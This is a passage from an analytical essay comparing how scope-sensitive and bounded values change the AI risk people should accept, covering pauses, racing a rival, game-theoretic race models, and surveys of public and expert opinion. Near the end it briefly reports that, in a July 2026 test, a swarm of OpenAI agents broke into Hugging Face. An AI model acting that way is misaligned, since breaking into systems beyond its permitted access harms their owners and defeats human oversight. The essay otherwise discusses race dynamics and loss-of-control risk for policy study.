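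Ada's limit depends heavily on how dangerous she thinks a launch would be today. She puts that risk at 20 percent, so even if a pause removed it entirely, she should not accept more than a 20 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent. Above that, she would be more likely to lose the future by pausing than by launching. If she put today's risk at 95 percent and thought a pause could cut it to 10 percent, her limit would be 94 percent. Two people with Ada's values could therefore take opposite sides on an open-ended ban because they disagree about the danger.

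Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence now would almost certainly kill everyone, have called for a pause treaty of unlimited duration. He adds that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. At their level of pessimism, this position makes sense even for someone who cares only about a vast future.

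### How likely is a permanent pause?

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes past moratoriums that were brief from those that later became indefinite legal bans. The brief ones include the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The author thinks an indefinite AI pause is somewhat plausible, and that campaigners could make it more likely by pushing for a pause in general terms. The author also thinks an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one and would probably do more harm than good.

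The author put the chance of something like an indefinite ban at between 10 and 50 percent. The chance that a given pause becomes permanent could be higher, because this estimate for society as a whole also covers futures with no pause. Ada's limit of 11 percent is near the bottom of the range, so if the author is right, Ada should reject many pauses that would halve a 20 percent risk. But the range is wide and reflects one person's judgement, and a handful of moratoriums on biological research is thin evidence about AI, which has far more money and military interest behind it.

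Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. People often discount the next few moments far more steeply than later ones. A swimmer who has decided to go in may hesitate at the edge of cold water, and an ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain the hesitation. A government that has agreed to launch on a certain date may likewise postpone when the date arrives, and again at each new date. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement if many developers were involved. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

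Regulators could instead allow advanced AI as soon as it met agreed safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify them precisely enough. Ada would have to watch for standards that no system could meet, since these would amount to a permanent ban.

She would mind some long bans more than others. In Binder's model, a ban that future generations repealed after 100 years would give humanity a 90 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent from launching now. For someone who wants only to live for centuries, that ban might as well be permanent. People with different values may have very different lengths of time in mind when they argue about whether a pause would be "indefinite".

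### Does waiting keep options open?

A common argument for pausing is that people can still launch later, but they cannot undo a launch that goes wrong. Economists study such choices with real options theory. For example, a company that could open a mine now may gain by waiting until next year, when it will know the price of the metal and can drop the plan if the price has collapsed. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the standard theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. He explains this as a race in which each tries to act before the other.

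The value of waiting for information depends on what people would do with it. Suppose the risk of a launch is either 5 or 35 percent, with equal probability, and a year of testing would show which. If Ben had to decide today, he would refuse to launch and keep his 0.9. With the test, he would launch if the risk were 5 percent, because launching would then be worth 0.95 to him, and otherwise refuse. He would get 0.925 on average.

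Ada gains nothing from the same test if the only alternative is never to launch, because she would launch even at a 35 percent risk. Her average is 0.8 of a success with or without the test. The test becomes useful to her if a bad result would lead to more safety work. If that work could cut the risk from 35 percent to 10, her average would also rise to 0.925. Ben values a pause partly because he can then decide not to launch, but Ada values it only if someone can use it to fix the system or choose a better time. A law that required tests and banned any system that failed them could therefore suit Ben but be useless to Ada, or even leave her worse off.

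A pause also keeps the option to launch open only for people who survive the pause. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait, most of them old or sick. Ada counts those deaths but accepts them because she expects the lower risk to save far more lives in the future. People who count only the living would see the pause as a large sacrifice for the benefit of people who may never exist.

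Whoever holds power when the pause ends will decide whether to launch advanced AI, and they may have worse values or weaker institutions than today's leaders. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that such people take power permanently and would waste the future even after a safe launch. For Ada, this has the same effect as adding 1 percentage point to the background risk. Her best wait falls from 29 years to about 7, and the AI risk she should accept rises from 0.9 percent to 9.5 percent.

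Institutions could also become wiser during a pause. If that raised the expected value of a successful future by only 0.05 percent a year, Ada should wait about 36 years. Anyone who argues for a long pause because humanity needs time to reflect is therefore relying on a forecast about institutions as well as one about safety research. A small error in the forecast about institutions can greatly change how long Ada should wait, because her calculation compares yearly changes of a fraction of a percent.

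Ben has a more immediate reason to care about institutions, since most of what he values is in the world the pause is meant to preserve. If enforcing a permanent ban required so much surveillance and coercion that he rated the result at 0.5 instead of 0.9, he should accept no more than a 25 percent chance that the pause would end that way. If he rated it below 0.8, he would rather take the 20 percent risk of launching now than certainly live under such a ban.

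## Which values favour racing a rival?

A developer that pauses alone may let a rival launch first. Racing improves the developer's chances of winning, but it leaves both sides less time for safety work and so raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone.

Suppose Ada runs one of two developers that are equally close to superintelligence. If she holds back, the rival launches with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and leaves her a share s of the resources that follow. If she races, the risk rises to 20 percent and each side wins half the time. Winning gives her everything, losing the race still gives her s, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If her own victory counts as 1, her options are worth:

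Hold back: 0.95 × V(s)

Race: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × V(s))

The two are equal when V(s) is 0.4/0.55, or about 73 percent. For Ada, V(s) is s, so she should race unless the rival would leave her more than 73 percent of everything. Ben and Cleo would need a far smaller share to prefer not racing. The table assumes that success multiplies humanity's resources by a billion.

| Value | Smallest share worth holding back for | As a multiple of today's resources |
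|---|---|---|
| Ada | 73% | 730 million |
| Cleo | 24 billionths | 24 |
| Ben | 0.3 billionths | 0.3 |

Cleo agreed with Ada about most launches and about permanent pauses, but on racing a rival she is much closer to Ben. The gain is so large that a millionth of it would take her to 99 percent of her ceiling. But she needs the rival to share a little of it, and she would race if the rival left her with only what humanity has today.

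These tiny shares are enough only if Ben and Cleo can count on getting them. If Ben expects nothing from the rival, holding back is worth 0 to him and racing is worth 0.4, so he races too. If the rival might leave him either plenty or nothing, he should hold back only when the chance of plenty is above 73 percent. Bargains that guarantee shares matter so much to Ben because his decision depends on how far he trusts the rival, whereas Ada's depends on the size of the share.

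Ben has even more reason to race if the rival might do something worse than leave him nothing. Suppose he rates lasting misery under a cruel regime at −9. He should then race if he sees more than a 2.7 percent chance that the rival would impose such a regime, even if the rival would otherwise leave him all he wants.

### What if the rival wants the same things?

The share s can also stand for how good the rival's future would be by Ada's values, whoever owned the resources. If the rival also wants as many good lives as possible, its victory would give her nearly everything she hopes for, so she should hold back. If the rival would use the galaxies to build monuments to its founder, s is close to zero. Scope-sensitive values therefore favour racing only if the person who holds them expects the rival to do little good by those values.

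| Rival's future, compared with one's own victory | Highest risk worth accepting in a race |
|---|---|
| Worthless | anything below 100% |
| 1% as good | 98% |
| 10% as good | 83% |
| 50% as good | 37% |
| 90% as good | 10% |
| Equally good | 5% |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. According to this table, they would tolerate that risk even if they thought the rival's future would be almost 90 percent as good as their own.

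They may also overestimate what the winner gets. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Without one, the losers would keep some power to protect their own interests, and s would be higher than people who favour racing assume. Dung adds that wanting to stop an adversary from gaining such an advantage is as much a reason to cooperate internationally as to race.

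People who mainly want a long and healthy life for everyone now alive could value each extra year equally and still care little about who wins. Life-extending medicine might use only a tiny share of a rich civilisation's resources, so a moderately generous rival could provide it. Their reason to race would be to get that medicine sooner. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, a 20 percent risk now gives the same life expectancy as a 5 percent risk in about seven years. If racing brought the launch forward by less than that, they should prefer the slower and safer launch.

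### Racing to the precipice

The two-developer case treats the risks as fixed. In practice, each developer chooses how careful to be, and its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) models this choice for any number of teams.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. Capability mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by lowering its safety level.

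A team's own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so 1 − e has the same role as V(s) did for Ada and Ben. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

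safety level = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when µ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
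| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Two teams with Ben's values, each sure that the other would leave it plenty, would be in the first row. Their restraint doesn't always make them safe, though. When each team knows only its own capability, two teams with little enmity end up with nearly equal scores, so even a slight cut in precautions can change who wins.

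Ignorance is safest in the model because a team that knows how it compares with others can see when cutting corners would help. If every capability is public, for example, the leading team takes risks when the second team is close behind. But secrecy has drawbacks that the model omits. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can stop teams from building trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that it makes public debate about the danger harder.

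Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

At full enmity, the teams in this model think defeat is as bad as disaster, so they have little reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes precautions that remove this risk but slow it down, though it can still win. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe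 −C.

Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. At the lower of the paper's two illustrative levels of technological uncertainty, its formulas make a mutual pause stable once C reaches about 1.6. Once C reaches about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. Between those thresholds, each state should do what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

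Ada and Ben would have very different values of C. If Ada thinks the rival's future is worthless, extinction is no worse for her than defeat, so her C is 0 and she races. If defeat would leave Ben with today's resources, he values defeat at 0.9, victory at 1 and extinction at 0. Compared with defeat, he would lose nine times as much from extinction as he would gain from victory, so his C is 9, just enough to make him pause whatever the rival does.

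A pause can also fail because one side is behind. If the leading state would win 90 percent of the time at equal levels of safety, and C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader should pause but the other state should race. The leader expects to win anyway, but the other state can improve its poor odds only by cutting corners on safety.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. Polls show that people are worried, but not how much national power they would give up for safety, which C measures. The model also assumes that a state that pauses can make its AI completely safe, which favours pausing.

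Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He imagines two risk-neutral players who must each decide whether to launch first or let the other do so. The winner's AI works with probability π, and if it fails, each player loses D. Each player's expected loss from failure, (1 − π) × D, is the same whoever launches first, so no catastrophe, however large, gives either player a reason to let the other go first. They may launch even when both expect to be worse off than if nobody did. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region".

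The result depends on the assumption that holding back leaves the risk unchanged. In Ada's case, holding back lowers the risk from 20 to 5 percent, so the catastrophe does not cancel out when she compares her options. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to start racing and can sustain cooperation if they would lose more from misaligned AI than they would gain by going first. He thinks his model fits a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether rivals can still slow each other down.

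Players who think they are safer than their rivals have an additional motive to race, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success, so those who most fear catastrophe may be the keenest to launch first. Even Ben, who might be content with a rival's success, might race if he thought the rival's launch carried a 20 percent risk and he could launch first with a 5 percent risk. But if both sides reason this way, they leave each other less time for safety work, and at least one of them is wrong about being safer.

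In Tan's model, sharing the prize equally removes the reason to go first. The loser's share needed to prevent premature launches approaches one half as the possible catastrophe grows. The players value the prize in proportion to its size, so only an equal split makes winning and losing equally attractive to them. For Ben, the value of a millionth of a billionfold gain would be within a hundredth of a percentage point of the value of total victory.

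### Does a taste for risk make people race?

These models assume that players calculate what is best for them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

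The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict unsafe choices either. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous move. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

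The experiment is weak evidence about a race that could kill everyone, because the setback affected only the player who took the risk. Payments in an experiment are also too small to distinguish people whose wants are nearly met from those who always want more. The experiment does suggest that a rival's behaviour can push people into unsafe choices whatever their attitude to risk, so a developer's values may poorly predict what it does once a race has begun.

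### Is any future but one's own worth much?

The strongest argument for racing at almost any risk is that only a future designed around the right values would be worth much, which makes s tiny. On this view, a rival could succeed, treat everyone kindly and settle the galaxies, and the future would still lose nearly all the value it could have had.

The view is one version of a broader idea that William MacAskill and a co-author call Dichotomy and criticise in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. Dichotomy is the claim that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If so, people who care about the long-term future should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. The essay examines three defences of Dichotomy, which have quite different implications for racing.

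One argument for a high s is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover and adopt the best values, so the rival's civilisation would end up in the same place as one's own. The essay replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Very rich people who run out of selfish uses for their wealth may spend the rest on ideals, but those ideals could be mistaken and lead them, for example, to build endless temples to a favoured god.

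Another defence is that value has a low upper limit, which many futures would nearly reach. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored Earth or beyond it. To its authors, no better future seems worth giving up this world for if the attempt carried a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction. Someone with these values has little reason to race a rival that would build such a utopia. But the authors doubt that badness has a limit too, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. A person who wants only a decent world might therefore still race a rival that could create suffering on a vast scale.

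The remaining defence is that the best use of resources produces more than a thousand times as much value per unit as other likely uses. If this is true and the rival would never choose the best use, s is below 0.1 percent, and the two-developer calculation supports racing at a risk of up to 99.8 percent.

The essay takes no position on this claim. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that is little evidence of what people are likely to build. Most arrangements of metal are not cars, yet General Motors still produces cars. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences could be extraordinarily good. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus. The essay also reports an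 informal poll in which most people refused a 50 percent chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but they may have refused only because they could not imagine such experiences.

Different groups may divide the universe between them. If people who pursue the best use control a tenth of it, the future is worth about a tenth of the maximum, even if the best use is a thousand times better than the others. Forethought's essay suggests that defending a star system may be much easier than conquering one, so an early division could last. A rival's victory in the AI race would then leave Ada with little only if it also kept people who share her values from settling space.

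Rejecting Dichotomy doesn't remove every reason to race. The essay separates an action's effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe from its effect on how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. For Ada, when s is 0.1, racing loses 0.015 through the extra danger and gains 0.36 through better futures, but when s is 0.9, it loses 0.135 and gains only 0.04. Someone who thinks futures vary by degrees may accept some extra danger for a better one, but not much if the rival's future is nearly as good. If the rival's future would be 5 percent worse than one's own, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to less than about 7.4 percent.

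### Would anyone accept a 99.9 percent risk?

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill compared an excellent society confined to our solar system with gambles on a larger one. If value is linear in resources, a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal society around all the stars humanity could affect could be better than the smaller society, even if the gamble would almost certainly end in extinction. MacAskill called this "wild". He also thought it problematic to give up the smaller society for a 10 percent chance of one 20 times as large, although the gamble has twice the average value. But he was also troubled by views on which extra resources add less and less value, and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

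He put a more personal version of the question to Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who also took part in the symposium. If MacAskill were galactic emperor and about to use everything as he thought best, would John instead prefer a 99.9 percent chance of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance that the universe would follow John's own values?

John stood by his position, calling himself a "super duper bullet biter" and saying that he might be the only person with exactly his values. He expected our descendants to face very fine choices about which kinds of computation matter, and thought that slightly different choices could lose almost all the value. Since MacAskill had said he was less sensitive to scale, John thought he might have reason to value his own judgement "nonillions" of times as much as MacAskill's.

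John's position becomes less extreme when no single person controls the future. MacAskill asked whether people who agreed with John might control part of it, and John conceded that he should be more humble about this. He guessed that people with broadly similar views had a 1 in 30 chance of converging on the same values, and that a twentieth of the elite might hold such views. Multiplying these gives an expected share of 1/600, or about 0.17 percent. John said he was making the numbers up, but if they were right, he should prefer an ordinary divided future to the 99.9 percent gamble, which offers only 0.1 percent of his ideal on average.

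A share of 1/600 would still justify racing at almost any risk if John were sure that winning would bring about his ideal future. But a developer's victory would put a company or government in charge, and few of its members would share his exact values. If both sides' futures were worth a tiny fraction of his ideal, he should compare them with each other. At the risks of 5 and 20 percent, racing is worthwhile only if his own side's future would be at least 37.5 percent better than the rival's, however far both fall short of his ideal.

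The same applies to less demanding views. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill imagines an 80 percent chance of surviving this century and a future worth only 10 percent of the best feasible one. Falling short of the best would then be a problem 36 times as large as failing to survive. He and Fin Moorhouse expect surviving civilisations to fall far short. But if both sides in a race would reach about 10 percent, racing to win would gain almost nothing and still raise the risk of catastrophe. John even worries that his own values will change, so a future he later controlled might also fall far short by his present standards.

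## Do these values explain what people say about AI risk?

Values explain only part of what people say about AI, because people also disagree greatly about how likely a catastrophe is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. If either estimate is right, Ada and Ben would have little to disagree about, despite their different values.

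Values matter most between these extremes. Suppose humanity can launch superintelligence today or wait ten years and launch it at half the risk. The table uses the earlier assumptions of a 0.1 percent background risk of extinction each year and, for people who count only those now alive, 1,400 years of life after a successful launch.

| Value | Prefers to wait if today's risk is above |
|---|---|
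| Ben | 0.2% |
| Ada | 2% |
| Years of life for people now alive | 13% (35% with Bostrom's higher death rate) |

All three would launch at a risk of 0.1 percent and wait at a risk of 50 percent. Between 2 and 13 percent, Ada and Ben would wait, but someone who counted only the living would launch. Many estimates fall in that range. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that forecasters with good records put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 percent, while AI researchers and company heads put it at between 2 and 25 percent. These figures include dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, so they are only a rough guide to the risk of a launch. Still, they suggest that values could divide people with moderate estimates, even though values would hardly affect what Yampolskiy or LeCun concludes.

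### How much risk will the public accept?

The psychologist Noetel and his colleagues came close to asking the public for a break-even risk in a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Someone who counted only years of life for people now alive should accept far more risk. Increasing their remaining years from 40 to 60 would justify a risk of up to 33 percent, or 26 percent with Bostrom's mildly diminishing returns. Ben would refuse the 1 percent risk only if he thought the offer would improve the world by less than 1 percent. Ada might refuse because the offer includes no new worlds to live on. If the catastrophe meant extinction, she would lose, in expectation, a hundredth of a vast future that humanity might reach anyway. Ada and a very contented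 Ben could therefore both refuse for opposite reasons.

Some people may have refused for reasons that have little to do with either value. Only 23 percent of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so some respondents may have doubted the benefits or suspected that the true risk was higher. Others may have objected to anyone imposing a risk of mass death on them, whatever the reward.

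Noetel's team also asked about delaying AI, and 80 percent would support a ten-year delay that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Ada and Ben would agree to it. Someone who cared only about people alive today and expected a successful launch to bring 1,400 years of life would reject it, because the delay would lower average life expectancy from 1,330 years to about 1,296, even at today's death rate. Most Australians therefore either care about something besides their own generation's lifespan or don't expect AI to lengthen it so much. Majorities supported even 50-year delays, though many of the adults who answered would die before such a delay ended.

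Polls in the United States suggest the same thing, though their questions are vaguer. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73 percent wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 percent wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. The institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it has a stake in the result. Ben and Ada might also both say yes to a pause until safety is proved, even though it could last forever and only Ben could accept that.

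### Do people count the lives that extinction would prevent?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99 to 100 percent was worse than the step from peace to 99 percent, because only extinction ends humanity's future. Parfit also predicted that most people would disagree, as Stefan Schubert explains in the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019).

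*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found it correct. Given no further information, only about 23 percent of the British public sample judged extinction uniquely bad in Parfit's sense. The share rose to about half when participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to about 77 percent when participants were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a future better than today's in every conceivable way.

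Many people therefore hold an impersonal view once they think about the future, but this doesn't make them scope-sensitive. To tell Ada from Ben, researchers would have to vary the number of people in that better future while keeping their lives equally good, and ask how much risk participants would accept to reach it. No published survey seems to have asked the public to trade safety for a future on that scale, and the Australian offer of 20 extra years is a much smaller benefit.

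*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that policy on global catastrophes should be based on the majority's view of future lives. Its author sees no good reason to favor a stranger alive today over one who will live in the future, but accepts that most people may disagree. The majority's view is hard to determine, because the experiments by Schubert and his colleagues show that a sentence of extra information can reverse it.

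In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) asked 2,147 people in the United States and China about priorities, across five studies. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but participants said the chance would have to be around 30 percent for prevention to become the highest priority. Ada would put prevention first at a far lower probability, provided that spending could reduce the risk, because she values a reduction of one percentage point more than almost anything else a government does. Most people seem to give the far future some weight, but far less than she does.

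### Why do believers in doom worry so little?

Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

A value that ignores future generations cannot explain this, because extinction would also kill the voters and their families. Some voters may have called extinction "likely" without believing it firmly enough to act on it, or may have been thinking of a distant century. Others may think politicians can do nothing to prevent extinction.

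Expecting human extinction might itself make people act as if they care less about the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, since they have reason to enjoy things sooner. The risk of individual death has a weaker effect, because people can leave children behind. In such a model, someone who expects extinction may spend less on long-term safety than an optimist with identical values. An observer who saw only their choices might conclude that the pessimist cared less about the future.

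People may also choose badly by their own standards. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studied how people divide resources among several threats to humanity. The task is harder than it looks because humanity must survive every threat, so the chances of survival multiply. If one threat has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and another has a 10 percent chance, humanity survives both 45 percent of the time. Removing the smaller threat entirely raises this to 50 percent, while cutting the larger one by the same 10 percentage points raises it to 54 percent. Participants often fell short of the best division, so the amount people would spend on a threat is an unreliable measure of how much they want humanity to survive.

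Campaigners have learned to talk about concerns other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Public support for slowing AI may therefore owe a lot to worries unrelated to extinction or the size of the future.

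### What do AI researchers want?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
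| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 35 percent of the researchers surveyed wanted slower progress and 38 percent wanted faster. Depending on the question's wording, 41 to 51 percent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10 percent. Unless very different groups answered the two questions, some researchers who saw a substantial risk must have preferred the current speed or a faster one. They may have valued the benefits highly enough to accept the risk, or thought that going slower would not reduce it. The survey did not separate these explanations.

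It also predates the AI agents that have since alarmed many researchers, and no later survey of that size seems to have repeated the question about speed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk.

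In a later survey that let AI researchers name their own worries, only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is consistent with the earlier figures, since a person can think extinction 10 percent likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives more direct evidence that beliefs drive the disagreement. The experts were split between seeing AI as a tool people can control and seeing it as an agent they may not be able to control. Those who knew least about the central ideas of AI safety were the least worried. Field treats this as a gap in knowledge, but worry could also lead people to learn more, since those who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to study the subject.

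Forecasters can disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some participants in a 2026 study thought AI would become so involved in everything that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Participants with lower estimates regarded many dangers as separate from AI. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics, and care equally about preventing them, but give very different estimates of the risk from AI.

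Ordinary sceptics give similar reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines objections to a 2023 statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an earlier poll, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Some of those who disagreed thought that people would keep AI under control or that AI could not cause such harm. Ada and Ben could each hold either belief.

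### What reasons do leaders and campaigners give?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has stated his values unusually clearly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He asks the industry to slow down, even though these hopes might seem to favor speed.

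He gives two reasons, both factual. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and during a test in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. Now he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He says he has worked on AI for 12 years because of its benefits, so his change of mind came from new beliefs about the danger and about how useful extra time would be.

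A short delay can be worthwhile even for someone who counts only people now alive. If the risk is 10 percent today, waiting two years would raise the average life expectancy of people now alive if it brought the risk below about 8.7 percent. This figure assumes today's death rate and 1,400 years of life after success. Amodei's conclusion therefore fits both Ada's values and those of someone who wants cures for the sick.

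In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he thinks careful developers and good laws can make the risk from building AI very small. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, but he calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Still, he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He and people who want a long pause therefore disagree largely about whether safety is achievable and what rivals would do.

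The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for less. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for help building the tools to slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, begins with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". Ada could read this as a future among the stars, and Ben as one without poverty or disease. Both could sign, because the means to slow down are useful to anyone who might later want to.

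Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their central belief in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about the book. The researchers asked how probable extinction or severe disempowerment was, how confident people were and how high a priority the danger should have, but not what sort of future people wanted. At a risk near 100 percent, almost any value favours waiting if waiting might help, so Yudkowsky and Soares's call for an indefinite treaty doesn't reveal their values. Their apparent wish to build superintelligence eventually is a better clue, because it suggests that they count the interests of people who do not exist yet.

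Some people want AI developed quickly for the sake of those now alive. One of them, replying online to Bostrom's 2026 paper, argued that laws which delay a cure harm the people who die waiting for it. The writer also rejected any morality in which 10²³ possible future people make the billions now alive count for almost nothing. Even with these values, the writer conceded that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Critics answered that slower progress might also be better for the living, since it could protect them from unemployment and concentrated power as well as from death. One critic added that people who fear AI often reason about the far future, but that many mainly fear losing their own lives and their families.

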